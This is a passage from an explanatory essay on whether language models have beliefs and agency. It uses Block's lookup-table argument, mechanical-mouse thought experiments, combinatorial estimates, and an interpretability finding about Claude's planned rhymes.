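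This is a good answer about people, but pauldfr, replying to Goldstein, raises another difficulty. Geologists think tectonic plates are real partly because plates *cause* earthquakes. Goldstein's approach doesn't require beliefs and desires to correspond to structured states inside the system. If a desire is only a good summary of what a system does, it is less clear that the desire causes anything.

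### The same behaviour from a list

Frankish (2024) observes in *What are large language models doing?* that if people produced the kind of text language models produce, we would assume that they wanted to be cooperative and believed that their words were cooperative. On the standard theory of action, such beliefs and desires would also have to cause the output, so we have to look inside the system. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein therefore investigate both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act.

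Ned Block's paper "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) contains the best-known argument that dispositions aren't enough. Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour and load the list into a machine. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that starts with it and types the next line. When the person replies, the machine finds a conversation that starts with all three lines, and so on.

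Ned Block imagined a machine that could converse for an hour by looking up replies its programmers had stored. It would seem intelligent the whole time, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had already done all the thinking. His example also applies to agency. If the machine haggled over a car, it would have all the dispositions of a buyer who wanted a low price, but it would only be looking up what to say, and nothing inside it would resemble a plan to get that price.

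The list would be enormous. If there are V possible tokens, there are Vⁿ possible sequences of n tokens, so each extra token makes the list V times as long. Even microgpt, which invents names of up to 16 letters, would need a row for every possible beginning of a name, from no letters to 15:

1 + 26 + 26² + … + 26¹⁵ ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ rows

Each row would need 27 probabilities, one for each token that could come next. The parameter file does the same job with 4,192 numbers.

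A model with 100,000 different tokens has 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of 16 tokens, about the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. If Kimi K3 also had 100,000 different tokens, there would be about 10 to the power of 5.2 million ways to fill its context of 1,048,576 tokens. Even if Block's programmers left out the nonsense and only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of 100 tokens.

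A list can also pass the adaptation test. Each of the mouse's trials can go in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, depending on which way it chooses, where it ends up and where the cheese is. A list of what to do after every possible series of ten trials needs 8¹⁰ rows, or about 1.07 billion. If the rows are right, a mechanical mouse that follows the list will go left after the cheese moves left, as a real mouse should. A desire for cheese also explains its behaviour as well as it explains a real mouse's.

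Another mechanical mouse keeps count of how often it has slipped and how often the cheese was on the right. It goes to the side where the cheese has usually been, unless it has slipped more often than not, in which case it goes to the other side. If the first mouse's list follows the same rule, the two mice always make the same choices.

Changing the second mouse's cheese tally from 9 to 1 makes it behave as though the cheese had been on the left, and the change goes on affecting later choices. Changing one row of the first mouse's list affects only what that mouse does after one exact series of trials. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* says that an internal representation counts as a belief if it is accurate, fits together with other representations, occurs across different topics and helps to produce the system's output. The tally partly meets these conditions,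 while a row of the list hardly meets them.

At least some inner states of large language models work more like the tally. Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, Claude formed a pattern for "rabbit". When Jack Lindsey and colleagues suppressed that pattern, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead, which still rhymed. The pattern was therefore one of the causes of the words that followed, and Claude could adjust the rest of the line when the pattern was gone.

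If agency depends on such causes, the policy can't be the agent, because the list and the tallies implement the same policy but differ in those causes. The file is a better candidate, since its weights determine which inner states will arise when a program runs them. But the stored numbers don't cause one another to change, and the plan for "rabbit" exists only during a run. Running isn't enough for agency, though, because Block's machine also runs.

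This is the strongest support so far for the running computation, but it doesn't make the computation the agent. A surgeon's decision about where to cut involves brain activity, but it is the surgeon who makes the cut. Similarly, a computer could be what acts, and the run could be the activity inside it when it acts.

The most serious objection is that nobody has said exactly which inner causes an agent needs. If they have to resemble ours, we might wrongly exclude an octopus, or an alien with a very different brain. If almost any causes will do, Block's machine counts as an agent, since finding a row causes it to type the next line.

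The mechanical mice show how hard it is to say when a system stops following a list and starts pursuing a goal. We could shorten a mouse's list by merging every series of trials that has the same two tallies. Each tally can be anything from 0 to 10, so this leaves 11 × 11 = 121 rows. The mouse now keeps its tallies and looks up what to do. We could then replace the 121 rows with the rule about which tallies are above half. The mouse makes the same choices in all three versions, and there is no obvious point at which it starts pursuing the cheese.

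No real computer could store a separate answer for every conversation of even 100 tokens, so a model that copes with nearly all of them must be working out at least some of its answers from states it reuses. Wide-ranging behaviour is therefore good evidence of the right sort of inner causes, even for someone who can't look inside. Narrow behaviour is not good evidence, because a stored list could easily produce it. The heater controller's 64 three-step histories would fit on a sheet of paper, and nobody could tell from the room's temperature whether the controller was calculating its answers or looking them up.
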